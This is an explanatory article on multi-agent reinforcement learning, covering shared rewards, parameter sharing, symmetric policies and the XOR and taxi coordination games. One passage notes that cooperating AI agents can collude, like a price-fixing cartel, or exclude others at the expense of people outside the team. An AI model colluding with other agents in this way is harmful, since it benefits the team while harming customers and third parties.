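# Does training agents on a shared reward with shared parameters produce cooperation?

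## Shared reward, shared parameters and the meaning of cooperation

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that receives observations and picks actions, such as a warehouse robot, a video game character or, increasingly, a copy of a language model that can use tools and send messages. Actions eventually lead to a reward, which is a number, and training adjusts the agents to increase it. The rule an agent uses to pick actions is its policy. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine what the policy is.

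Developers who want agents to work as a team often give every agent the same reward (a shared reward) and run every agent on one set of network weights (parameter sharing). Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace parameter sharing to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan and its use with deep networks to 2017. The approach now works at the scale of large language models. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists on one set of weights and one collective reward. With a shared reward, no agent can gain at another's expense, but whether the agents learn to cooperate still depends on what the shared network can represent and on what one means by cooperation.

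### Two taxis and one payoff

A table of four numbers can define most of the terms. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. The taxis choose which group to pick up at the same moment, and each number in the table is the reward both taxis receive.

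| | Mobile drives home | Mobile drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto drives home** | 1 | 2 |
| **Auto drives to work** | 2 | 1 |

If the two taxis, Auto and Mobile, both drive home or both drive to work, only one group gets its ride and the payoff is 1. If one drives home and the other drives to work, both groups travel and the payoff is 2.

This is a common-payoff game, in which, for each combination of actions, every player receives the same payoff. In most games, each cell would need one number per player.

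A joint policy specifies how every agent behaves. "Auto drives home, Mobile drives to work" is a joint policy, and so is "Auto tosses a coin, Mobile always drives home". An optimal joint policy has the highest expected shared reward possible when the agents may behave differently. The taxis have two optimal joint policies, each with an expected shared reward of 2, in which one taxi drives home and the other drives to work.

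In a symmetric policy, every agent follows the same rule and draws its random choices independently. If both taxis always drive home, the policy is symmetric and the shared reward is 1. If each taxi tosses its own fair coin, the four cells are equally likely and the average payoff is (1 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. This is the best symmetric policy in this game, meaning the one with the highest expected shared reward.

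A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. It is a Nash equilibrium for Auto to drive home and Mobile to drive to work, because the payoff falls from 2 to 1 if only one taxi switches. Both driving home is not an equilibrium, because either taxi could raise the payoff to 2 by switching. In a common-payoff game, an optimal joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium because no change can improve on the maximum payoff.

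### What sharing weights does to learning

Few real tasks fit in a table. Ten agents with three actions each already need 59,049 cells, and that is for a single decision. So developers usually start from some arbitrary policy and improve it in small steps. One common way to choose the step is a policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, give the classic version, an algorithm from 1992 named REINFORCE. In slightly simplified notation:

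∇J(θ) = E[ G · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward they earn. The symbol ∇ means the direction in which to move the weights to increase what follows it. The policy π(a | s; θ) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, G is the total reward that came afterwards, and E is an average over many tries. The update therefore pushes each action the agent took towards being more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed.

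With several agents, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' own probabilities; Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the joint policy in exactly this way. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the formula splits into one push per agent. If agent 1 has weights θ₁, agent 2 has weights θ₂ and so on, each push changes only that agent's weights. Parameter sharing adds a constraint:

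θ₁ = θ₂ = … = θₙ = θ

When agents share parameters, their gradients are summed and applied to the same weights. Kuba and colleagues state that sharing parameters is equivalent to constraining every agent's parameters to be equal, and warn that this constraint can, in principle, rule out the best solution. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) write the same constraint in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and give a smaller model as the reason for sharing parameters.

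The taxi example shows how this constraint can prevent learning. Suppose each taxi is equally likely to drive to work or home, and on one try Auto drives to work, Mobile drives home and the team earns 2. With separate weights, Auto becomes more likely to drive to work and Mobile more likely to drive home, as desired. With shared weights and identical inputs, the update from Auto's action raises the probability of driving to work and the update from Mobile's lowers it by the same amount, so the probability stays the same.

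Let p be the probability that Auto drives to work and q the probability that Mobile does. If the taxis have separate weights, p and q can vary independently, so the possible joint policies form a square. One network that receives the same input for both taxis can only produce policies on the diagonal, where p = q. The two optimal joint policies are at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are not on that diagonal.

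Agents that share a network can still behave quite differently if they observe different things. Developers often add an agent label to the input, such as an identity number or a role description, to indicate which agent the network is acting for. Terry and colleagues prove that one labelled policy can represent any collection of separate policies, although training does not reliably find the one developers want. The specialists in Avalon-M1 likewise differ only in their input text, starting with the role that the chief executive wrote for each.

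### Why developers share weights

The main attraction of sharing parameters is that agents can learn from each other's experience. Christianos and colleagues imagine a team of robots running a restaurant. If all the cooks use one network, no cook has to learn separately how to chop ingredients. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every agent's experience goes into one store, and each update to the network draws on experience from the whole population.

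Sharing parameters also leaves fewer weights to train. In one of Christianos and colleagues' tasks, the shared network has about 18,000 weights, while ten separate networks of that size would have 180,000. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives bounds on how much data a team needs to learn, and these count a block of shared weights only once, however many agents use it. The reduction is modest because it changes only constant factors in the bounds.

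Some tasks call for agents to act alike. In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) built a game that rewards agents for choosing identical actions. Sixteen agents sharing one network averaged the full reward of 1.00, while sixteen with separate networks averaged 0.07.

A shared policy also has no fixed team size, because adding an agent means running another copy. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in teams of four and then ran the same weights in teams of up to sixteen. They drew each agent's name at random for every attempt so that the model couldn't learn habits tied to a particular name. On a task that required the agents to combine private information, the teams stayed ahead of the comparison methods with up to twelve agents, but every method struggled at sixteen.

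### Why developers share reward

The best evidence for a shared reward comes from that same task. Each of four agents receives a private whole number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any one agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. Teams with a shared reward solved 93% of new problems, compared with 13% when Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own correct list.

An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates, so an agent trained on an individual reward gains nothing by sending it. As training went on, more and more of these agents read their teammates' messages before sending anything, and many ended up never sending at all. A shared reward removes the dilemma because every agent gains when any teammate gets the answer right.

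It is less clear how far this generalises. In a second task, where the agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit, individual rewards did about as well as the shared one. Any agent can find that exit alone, and reading a teammate's report helps an agent earn its own reward. Jha and colleagues also trained each condition only once, on small models, though the gap of 80 percentage points in the first task is unlikely to be due to chance. A shared reward worked on both tasks, which is useful because developers seldom know in advance which kind they have.

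The other reason is convenience. A shared reward lets developers skip credit assignment, the hard problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result. Jha and colleagues run eight team attempts at each problem, compare each team's reward with the average of the eight, and apply the resulting score (the advantage) to every piece of text that every member of that team produced. Zarov and colleagues also use one collective advantage, with no estimate of any agent's contribution, and found it enough to train useful organisations. This was not certain to work. For Kimi K2.5, another language-model system, developers trained only the agent that directs the others and froze the rest, partly because they could not tell which agents deserved the credit. The drawback of a shared reward is that an idle member of a winning team gets the same encouragement as the member responsible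 for the win, so training has to rely on many attempts to average this out.

### Three things that "cooperation" can mean

In much of the technical literature, "cooperative" describes only the reward. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, an early paper on policy gradients for teams by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, defines cooperative games as those in which both agents have the same payoff structure. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, by Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), labels all 25 of its tasks fully cooperative because all agents receive identical rewards. Five of those tasks are battles in the video game StarCraft, in which the team must destroy an enemy team. The paper compares nine algorithms by the reward each earns, so under this usage a team cooperates well if it scores well.

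Most people would also want to know whether the agents act in ways that depend on and help a partner. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) counts this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. It records an interdependence whenever one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action needs, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a soup and the cooks were not merely passing it back and forth.

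Reward was a poor guide to the number of constructive interdependences. Biswas and colleagues paired agents from several training methods with copies of themselves in a kitchen where one cook can do the whole job alone. Agents from two of the methods, COLE and HSP, both earned a reward of 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependences and the HSP pair 1.82. Reward and interdependence were much more closely correlated in a second kitchen, where neither cook can finish a soup without the other. With human partners, the correlation was 0.81 there and 0.19 in the first kitchen. High reward is therefore good evidence of mutual help mainly when the task is impossible without it. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about teams of language models, which may succeed through individual effort or fail despite cooperating fairly well.

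One objection is that the count is too narrow. Two cooks who divide the kitchen and keep out of each other's way would score zero, though many people would call that good teamwork. This partly weakens the comparison of COLE with HSP, but it applies much less to another test, in which the partner was a simple program that kept placing onions on the counter for the agent to use. COLE agents failed to take up 89% of these offers. HSP agents took up none, and their teams earned nothing. When Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the training reward, the agents learned to produce more of it and their task reward stayed about the same. Mutual help was already possible, but the ordinary reward gave the agents no particular reason to learn it.

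In its broadest sense, cooperation means that things turn out well for everyone affected. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines problems of cooperation as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) sets the goal as high joint welfare in interactions with other agents, human and non-human. Much of the difficulty comes from partly conflicting interests, where questions of trust, deception and broken promises arise. A common-payoff game by definition has none of this within the team.

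That does not remove the conflicts in the world. Two software assistants may work for two different people, and a single team score can be high while one of those people gets nearly all the benefit. Cooperation can also harm people outside the team. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion among the dangers of cooperative skill. The members of a price-fixing cartel, for example, coordinate closely, help one another and raise their joint profit at their customers' expense. Maximising a shared reward would guarantee good outcomes for everyone only if the reward were a sound social welfare function, a formula that turns the well-being of everyone affected into one score, and counts of soups served or battles won do not measure well-being.

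Two questions remain for the games and experiments. The first is whether agents that share one policy can reach the optimal joint policy, or whether following the same rule keeps them from taking the different roles that earn the most reward. The second is whether the members of a team that does reach it help one another, and whether the people affected by the team end up better off.

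## Two agents that must choose different actions

The smallest game in which a shared policy reduces reward has two agents, two actions and a single move. Fu and colleagues call it the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or". Both agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one.

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes action 1** | 0 | 1 |
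| **Agent 1 takes action 2** | 1 | 0 |

Two joint policies are optimal, each earning a shared reward of 1. Either agent 1 always takes action 1 and agent 2 always takes action 2, or the other way round.

Now run both agents on one network with no agent label. The game offers nothing to observe, so the network receives the same input for both agents and gives both the same probability p of taking action 1. They end up with different actions in two ways. Agent 1 takes action 1 and agent 2 takes action 2 with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − p)p. The expected reward is the sum:

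2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²

The squared term is never negative, so the reward cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only at p = 1/2. The best symmetric policy is therefore a fair coin toss, which earns half as much as the optimal joint policy. A larger network or longer training would not help, because the bound holds for every p a network could produce.

Policy-gradient training finds this coin toss because the slope of 2p(1 − p) is 2(1 − 2p), which is positive below 1/2 and negative above it, so the gradient pushes p towards 1/2 from either side. But once training is over, developers often switch off the randomness and have each agent take its most probable action. Both agents then take the same action every time and get no reward. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) measured both cases in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*. Six existing training methods scored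 0.5 when the agents drew their actions at random from the learned policy, and 0 when they took the most probable action.

### Three versions of the taxi game

The two taxis from the previous section play the same game with 1 added to every payoff, so a shared policy earns 1 + 2p(1 − p). This is at most 1.5, while the optimum is 2. The loss is 0.5 in both games, but it is half of the optimal reward in the XOR game and a quarter in the taxi game. Adding a constant to every payoff changes these percentages but not the agents' problem, so it is better to compare absolute losses.

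Emmons and colleagues also describe a version in which both groups of passengers are so large that each needs both taxis. The payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same place and 0 if they split up. Sharing a policy does not lower the best achievable reward here, because both taxis can always drive home. The coin toss is now the worst symmetric policy, with an expected reward of 0.5.

In another version, Auto has a permit to enter only the work area and Mobile has one only for the home area. The payoff is 2 if each goes where its permit is valid, 1 if both go to the same place and 0 if each goes where it has no permit. If Auto drives to work with probability p and Mobile with probability q, the expected reward is 1 + p − q. Separate policies can learn this easily, since raising p and lowering q always increases the reward. With one shared, unlabelled policy, p equals q, so the reward is always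 1 and the gradient is zero. This is 1 less than the best possible reward, a loss twice as large as in the XOR game and the original taxi game.

### The general two-action game

The same calculation works for any payoffs, as long as it makes no difference which agent takes which action. Let the payoff be a if both agents choose the first action, d if both choose the second and b if they differ. When both choose the first action with probability p, the expected reward is

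V(p) = a·p² + 2b·p(1 − p) + d·(1 − p)²

or, after collecting the powers of p,

V(p) = d + 2(b − d)p − (2b − a − d)p²

Suppose first that b exceeds both a and d. The number 2b − a − d is then positive, and V is an upside-down parabola with a single peak. Setting its slope to zero gives the best symmetric policy:

p* = (b − d) / (2b − a − d)

This always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the best symmetric policy has to involve some randomness. Putting p* back into V gives a reward of d + (b − d)² / (2b − a − d). The optimal joint policy earns b, and subtracting one from the other leaves

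loss = (b − a)(b − d) / (2b − a − d)

If b does not exceed both a and d, the largest payoff in the table is a or d. The agents get that payoff by always choosing the same action, which a shared policy can do, so the loss is zero.

The table below applies the formula to the XOR game, two of the taxi games, and a made-up variant in which the trip home is worth more and two taxis driving home earn 1.5. In the taxi games, the first action is driving home.

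| Game | a | d | b | Best p | Best symmetric reward | Optimal reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two taxis | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two taxis, trip home worth more | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Large groups need both taxis | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both agents choose the first action, they earn b − a less than the optimum, and if both choose the second, they earn b − d less. The loss from sharing parameters is the product of these two shortfalls divided by their sum. It is always less than the smaller shortfall but at least half of it, so sharing parameters loses little whenever either shortfall is small. For example, if two taxis that both drove home earned 1.9, the loss would be only 0.09, and the best random mixture would earn just 0.01 more than always driving home.

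The formula doesn't cover the version with permits, because the payoff there depends on which agent goes where. A shared policy produces the good split and the bad split equally often, so it earns the average of their payoffs, (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, while separate policies can always choose the good split and earn 2.

### Why separate policies escape

Give the two agents in the XOR game their own weights, so that agent 1 takes action 1 with probability p and agent 2 does so with probability q. The expected reward becomes

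p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq

The slope for agent 1 is 1 − 2q and the slope for agent 2 is 1 − 2p. If agent 2 favours action 1, then q is above 1/2, the slope for agent 1 is negative, and training moves agent 1 towards action 2. This lowers p and so raises the slope for agent 2, which makes agent 2 more likely to stay with action 1.

Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can learn an optimal policy in this game when trained by stochastic policy gradient, which estimates the gradient from random tries. The proof first shows that a small change can improve any policies that are not optimal. If the agents earn more than 0 but less than 1, shifting slightly towards the optimal pair of actions they already play more often raises the reward. If they earn nothing, they must both be taking the same action every time, so adding a little randomness to either policy raises the reward.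 The second half of the proof relies on an earlier result that noisy gradient methods can escape points where the reward is flat but not at a peak.

The only such flat point is p = q = 1/2, where both slopes are zero. If p = 1/2 + u and q = 1/2 + v, the reward is 1/2 − 2uv. The reward therefore falls if the two probabilities move away from 1/2 in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. This is called a saddle point because a saddle also curves down at the sides and up at the front and back. A shared policy can only move p and q together, so this point is its maximum. Agents with separate weights can still increase the reward by moving p and q in opposite directions.

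Getting onto that way up takes some initial difference between the agents. Suppose each training step changes a probability by a small number η times its slope. Subtracting the update for q from the update for p gives

(p − q) after the step = (1 + 2η) × (p − q) before the step

Any gap between the agents therefore grows by a constant percentage each step. With η = 0.1 it grows by 20% per step, so agents that start at 0.505 and 0.495 need 26 steps to reach 1 and 0. But a gap of exactly zero stays zero, so two separate networks that start with the same policy and follow the exact gradient would learn the same policy as a shared network. They would converge to choosing each action with probability 0.5.

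Random starting weights normally prevent this. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) proves for a wide range of gradient methods that a random starting point has zero probability of leading to a saddle point of this kind, even without noise during training. In the XOR game, the starting points that lead to the saddle point are those on the line p = q, and a random point in a square almost never falls exactly on its diagonal. The same pattern appears in longer games with more agents. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) shows that when separate agents have identical rewards, a Nash equilibrium in which every agent gives every action some probability is a saddle point, and an equilibrium in which every agent would lose by deviating alone is a local peak.

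Two copies of one pretrained model start exactly on the diagonal, so noise has to separate them, and in practice it does so quickly. Under the REINFORCE rule from the previous section, a try that earns 0 changes nothing. A try that earns 1 makes each agent more likely to repeat what it just did, and because the agents did opposite things on that try, the first success pushes them apart. Averaged over many tries from the coin-toss point, these pushes cancel, because the two successful outcomes are equally likely. But an actual run follows one particular sequence of tries, and whichever outcome gets ahead tends to stay ahead. With shared weights, the two agents' pushes cancel within every try, so noise can't separate them.

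### Methods that split the team's value

Many training methods for teams learn a value for each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. The value is an estimate of the reward that will follow, and the agents take the action with the highest value. A team has too many joint actions to learn a separate value for each, so these methods calculate the team's value from one value per agent. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the early method VDN adds the agents' values together. QMIX combines them with a small network in which raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Both follow a rule called Individual-Global-Max, which says that if each agent picks the action with the highest individual value, the result must be the joint action with the highest team value.

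VDN computes the team's value by adding a number for agent 1's action to a number for agent 2's action, so the two diagonals of the table must have the same sum. In the XOR game, one diagonal sums to 0 and the other to 2, so VDN cannot represent that table. Its closest fit to the whole table is 0.5 in every cell, which gives neither agent a reason to prefer one action over the other.

Fu and colleagues prove that every method that follows the Individual-Global-Max rule has this problem. Suppose agent 1's values rank action 1 above action 2. Under the rule, agent 1 must then take action 1 in every best joint action. But the pair in which agent 1 takes action 2 and agent 2 takes action 1 is equally good, since it also pays 1. The same contradiction arises if agent 2 prefers one action. If neither agent has a preference, the rule makes all four pairs equally good, although two of them pay nothing.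 The proof does not depend on whether the agents' values come from one network or two, so separate weights do not help such a method represent the game.

However, the agents only need to find one good cell, not represent the whole table, so the theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds. When Fu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and a more flexible method, QPLEX, on all four cells equally often, none of them got the table right. When the methods instead explored in the usual way, mostly taking the action that looked best and occasionally a random one, all three learned a value close to 1 for one of the two optimal pairs. Their estimates for other cells could still be badly wrong, but in a game with one move the agents can ignore cells they won't use. Such errors matter more in longer games, and QMIX and QPLEX both failed in Bridge, a many-step relative of the XOR game.

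Shared weights bring back the original problem when the agents act. If both agents have the same values, they rank the same action highest and always clash, which explains why QMIX scored 0 in the test by Patil and colleagues. Removing QMIX's restriction on how the values combine does not prevent this clash. Hu and colleagues remove it and prove that, with mostly greedy exploration, learning moves away from wrong solutions and settles only on the best joint action. But their proof assumes that there is exactly one best joint action, so it does not cover the XOR game, which has two.

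### Identical and independent

Sharing a policy is only half of the reason for the loss. The other half is that each agent makes its random choice independently. Suppose each agent, taken alone, behaves like a fair coin, and let ρ be the correlation between the two coins, which runs from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). The expected reward in the XOR game is

(1 − ρ) / 2

Agents that flip independent coins have ρ = 0 and earn 0.5 on average. If their coins always land on opposite sides, they earn the full reward of 1, even though both agents still have the same 50% chance of each action.

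Independence alone does no harm either. Two agents with separate policies, one of which always takes action 1 and the other action 2, are independent and earn 1. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) proves more generally that when agents may have separate policies and can all see the full history, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and linking the agents' choices cannot improve on it. For a single move, this is because a random policy earns a weighted average of the cells in the table, which cannot exceed the largest cell.

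The loss arises when policies are both independent and identical, though authors sometimes attribute it to independence alone. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) considers five drones of which exactly two must climb to a higher altitude. If each drone climbs independently with probability 0.4, the team succeeds 34.56% of the time, and no other common probability does better. The paper presents this as a limit on independent policies in general. But if an engineer designated drones 1 and 2 as the climbers, the policies would still be independent and the team would succeed every time without coordinating in flight.

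One remedy is to link the agents' random choices through a signal that both receive. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) works through this for the XOR game. Both agents see a coin toss that comes up 0 or 1. On a 0, agent 1 takes the first action and agent 2 takes the second, and on a 1 they swap. The agents always choose different actions, and each of the two optimal arrangements occurs half the time.

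This works because the two agents respond to the coin differently, so they already have different policies. Identical agents that see the same coin gain nothing from it, because whichever way it lands, they still share one probability of taking action 1 and earn at most 0.5. Agents that share a policy need a signal that looks different to each of them, as when a dispatcher tosses one coin and sends "home" to one taxi and "work" to the other.

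The agents can also produce such a signal themselves. In Patil and colleagues' method, each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it to the others, and the shared network processes an agent's input differently depending on how its number ranks. This scored 1.0 on the XOR game, whether the agents sampled their actions or took the most probable one. Removing the part of the network that uses the ranking, or replacing it with generic random noise, lowered the scores back to 0.5 with sampling and 0 with the most probable action. Private randomness would not work here, because the agents have to compare their numbers. The only remaining risk is a tie. If two agents each draw k random bits, they tie with probability 1/2ᵏ, or about 0.1% for ten bits.

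### Acting in turn

The agents can do without random numbers if one of them moves first and the other sees what it did. Fu and colleagues call this an auto-regressive policy, a term from language modelling, where a model generates each word with the earlier words as input. If x is the first agent's action and y the second agent's, the joint policy is

π(x, y) = π(x) · π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability of y given that the first agent has already taken x. When agents choose independently, the second factor is just π(y). *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, by the chain rule of probability, policies of this form can represent any distribution over joint actions, whereas products of independent policies cannot.

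In the XOR game, the first agent can toss a fair coin and the second can take whichever action is left. Each optimal pair then has probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, the two pairs of matching actions have probability 0, and the expected reward is 1. A single set of weights is enough because the network's input now differs between the agents. The space for a teammate's action is empty for the first agent and filled for the second. Fu and colleagues trained their auto-regressive agents this way, with one shared network and no agent label.

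Acting in turn also makes the learning problem easier. Let p be the probability that the first agent takes action 1, r the probability that the second agent responds to action 1 with action 2, and s the probability that it responds to action 2 with action 1. The expected reward is

p·r + (1 − p)·s

If p, r and s all start at 1/2, the reward is 0.5, as before. But the reward's slope is now p with respect to r and 1 − p with respect to s, so both slopes are 1/2. The network can therefore improve from the first step without relying on chance to break a tie. Once the second agent always responds correctly, the first agent's probability p no longer affects the reward.

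That freedom lets a team keep several good arrangements available. In a version with four agents and four actions, the team earns 1 only if all four actions are different, which is true of 24 of the 256 joint actions. The auto-regressive policy of Fu and colleagues learned to use all 24, while separate policies settled on one. Both earn the full reward in this game, so the auto-regressive policy improves on separate policies only by adding variety, but it earns more reward than a shared policy whose agents act simultaneously.

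Seeing a teammate's action can also let agents use tactics that need close timing. *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account of the same research, describes two soldiers facing one enemy in StarCraft. Soldiers with auto-regressive policies stood still and took turns firing. Since the enemy walks towards whoever attacked it last, it kept turning back and forth between them and died before it could reach either. Soldiers trained with independent policies never learned this tactic and kept moving to stay out of reach.

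When agents act in sequence, later agents must wait for earlier ones and need a reliable way to see what they did, and the number of rounds grows with the size of the team. Fu and colleagues also found that auto-regressive policies learn more slowly than separate ones, particularly in large teams. The agents must also agree on an order. Patil and colleagues prove that identical agents are exactly as likely to do this by exchanging random bits as they are to solve the XOR game itself. This is a serious obstacle for a swarm of interchangeable robots with no one in charge, but it hardly matters for software agents on one server, where a scheduler can put them in any fixed order.

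## Why changing one agent cannot improve the best symmetric policy

Suppose a developer has trained the two taxis on one shared policy, and both now toss a fair coin to decide where to drive. They earn 1.5 on average when 2 is possible. Leaving Mobile alone and training Auto further on its own copy of the weights would not raise this average. Against a partner that tosses a fair coin, Auto earns (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 whether it always drives home or always drives to work, so any mixture of the two also earns 1.5.

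Emmons and colleagues prove that in any common-payoff game with interchangeable agents, not just the taxi game, every locally optimal symmetric policy is a Nash equilibrium. A symmetric policy is locally optimal if no symmetric policy with slightly different probabilities earns more. The theorem therefore covers the best symmetric policy and any worse local optimum where training might stop. If no small change made by all the agents together earns more, then no change by a single agent does either, however large.

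Agents are interchangeable if the payoff stays the same when they swap policies. The taxi game with permits shows why the theorem must assume interchangeable agents. Every symmetric policy earns 1 in that game, so every one is locally optimal. But if both taxis toss coins, Auto can raise the expected reward to 1.5 by always driving to work, where its permit is valid.

Agents can be interchangeable even if they end up in different situations, as long as the developer chooses a plan for every situation in advance and each agent is equally likely to land in any of them. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, two robots reach a resource that only one can use. The resource is worth 6 if the robot that gets it has a high need and 4 if it has a low need. Each robot's need is equally likely to be high or low, and the other robot can't observe it. If both robots are cautious, one gets the resource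 at random. If only one is aggressive, it takes the resource, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it.

The best shared plan is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when need is high. Under this plan, a robot with high need can expect a team reward of 5.5 whether it is cautious or aggressive, so it cannot raise the reward by changing its own behavior alone. The plan earns 5.04 on average (the paper reports 4.28, but its own payoffs give 5.04). The team would earn 5.25 on average if robot 1 were aggressive only when its need was high and no other robot were ever aggressive.

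### The proof

The proof shows that if one agent could raise the reward by deviating, the shared policy is not locally optimal. Let n agents share a policy that earns V. If some deviation raises the reward, so does some single action, because the reward from a random mixture is an average of the rewards from its actions. Call that action a and the gain g. The team earns V + g if one agent always plays a and the others keep the shared policy.

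Now let every agent make the same small change. With probability ε it plays a, and otherwise it follows the old policy. The new policy is still symmetric, and its reward depends on how many agents switch:

- Nobody switches, with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the team earns V.
- Exactly one agent switches, with probability nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, and the team earns V + g. It doesn't matter which agent it is, because they are interchangeable.
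- Two or more switch, with probability at most n(n − 1)ε² / 2. The result could be terrible, so let D be the most the team could lose compared with V.

The reward therefore changes by at least

nε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ · g − [n(n − 1) / 2] · ε² · D

Halving ε roughly halves the first term but quarters the second, so the first term is larger once ε is small enough. Suppose there are ten agents, and the team gains 0.1 if one switches but could lose 100 if several do. With ε at 1%, the expected gain is about 0.009 and the possible expected loss is 0.45, so the shift could lower the expected reward. With ε at 0.01%, the expected gain is about 0.0001 and the expected loss is at most 0.000045. A symmetric policy very close to the original therefore earns more, which contradicts the assumption that the original was locally optimal.

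When all n agents make the same tiny change, the reward changes by about n times as much as when one agent makes it alone, so the reward's slope along this shared shift is n times g at the start. Training a shared policy therefore already exploits every improvement that a single agent could make alone. It can miss improvements that need two agents to do different things.

The converse of the theorem is false, since a symmetric policy can be a Nash equilibrium without being the best one. For example, when large groups need both taxis, tossing coins is the worst symmetric policy, but it is still a Nash equilibrium because neither taxi can change the expected reward alone.

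### Retraining one agent

Emmons and colleagues apply the theorem to a common way of improving a trained team, in which a developer stops requiring all agents to act alike and continues training one of them. If shared training has reached a local optimum, this cannot raise the reward, because at least two agents have to change to raise it.

The agents don't have to change at the same time. Auto can stop tossing its coin and always drive home without lowering the team's expected reward. If the developer then retrains Mobile, it learns to drive to work and the team earns 2. But Auto's change doesn't raise the reward by itself, so a developer who trains the agents in turn has to rely on noise to move Auto off its coin toss, or choose an action for it.

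Not every agent needs its own policy. Emmons and colleagues describe four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two next to it. A group is worth 2 if it can reach both food and drink, 1 if it can reach only drink and 0 if it can reach no drink. If all four butlers share a policy, the best policy is to hold food with probability 0.41, which earns an average of 1.66 per group. If the developer instead uses two policies, each shared by two opposite butlers, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and every group is worth 2.

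The same theorem helps anyone who wants a team to stay as it is, because a taxi's owner who cares about the common payoff has no reason to reprogram that taxi alone. The result still holds approximately when the assumptions are only approximately true. If each agent's payoffs differ from the common payoff by up to some small amount, one agent can gain at most twice that amount by deviating. Training also rarely stops exactly at a peak. Emmons and colleagues measure the distance between the trained joint policy and the one at the peak as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If this distance is δ, one agent can gain at most 4δ times the largest absolute payoff in the table. For the taxis, a distance of 0.01 would let one agent gain at most 0.08.

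### Small changes by several agents

Two agents may easily improve a policy that no single agent can improve alone. The taxis' coin toss is a saddle point like the one in the XOR game, so the reward rises as soon as the taxis' probabilities move apart. Emmons and colleagues prove in their other main theorem that, in a non-degenerate common-payoff game, a locally optimal symmetric policy is also locally optimal among all joint policies if and only if it is deterministic.

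"Non-degenerate" excludes games in which agents' choices make no difference at an equilibrium. A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if at least two agents could each switch to another action without lowering the reward. An equilibrium with random choices is degenerate if the reward is the same whatever those choices turn out to be. The following game, adapted from Emmons and colleagues, has an equilibrium of the deterministic kind. It uses 1.1 where their table has any number slightly above 1.

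| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: b** | 1 | −10 | 1.1 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 1 | 1.1 | −10 |

The best symmetric policy is for both agents to play a. If they instead shared a policy that played b and c 5% of the time each, they would sometimes collide and earn −10, which would lower their average reward to about 0.95. But when one agent plays a, the reward is 1 whatever the other does. If agent 1 shifts 10% of its probability to b and agent 2 shifts 10% to c, they earn 1.1 in 1% of tries and 1 in the rest, so their average reward rises to 1.001. A small joint change can therefore improve the best symmetric policy, even though that policy is deterministic.

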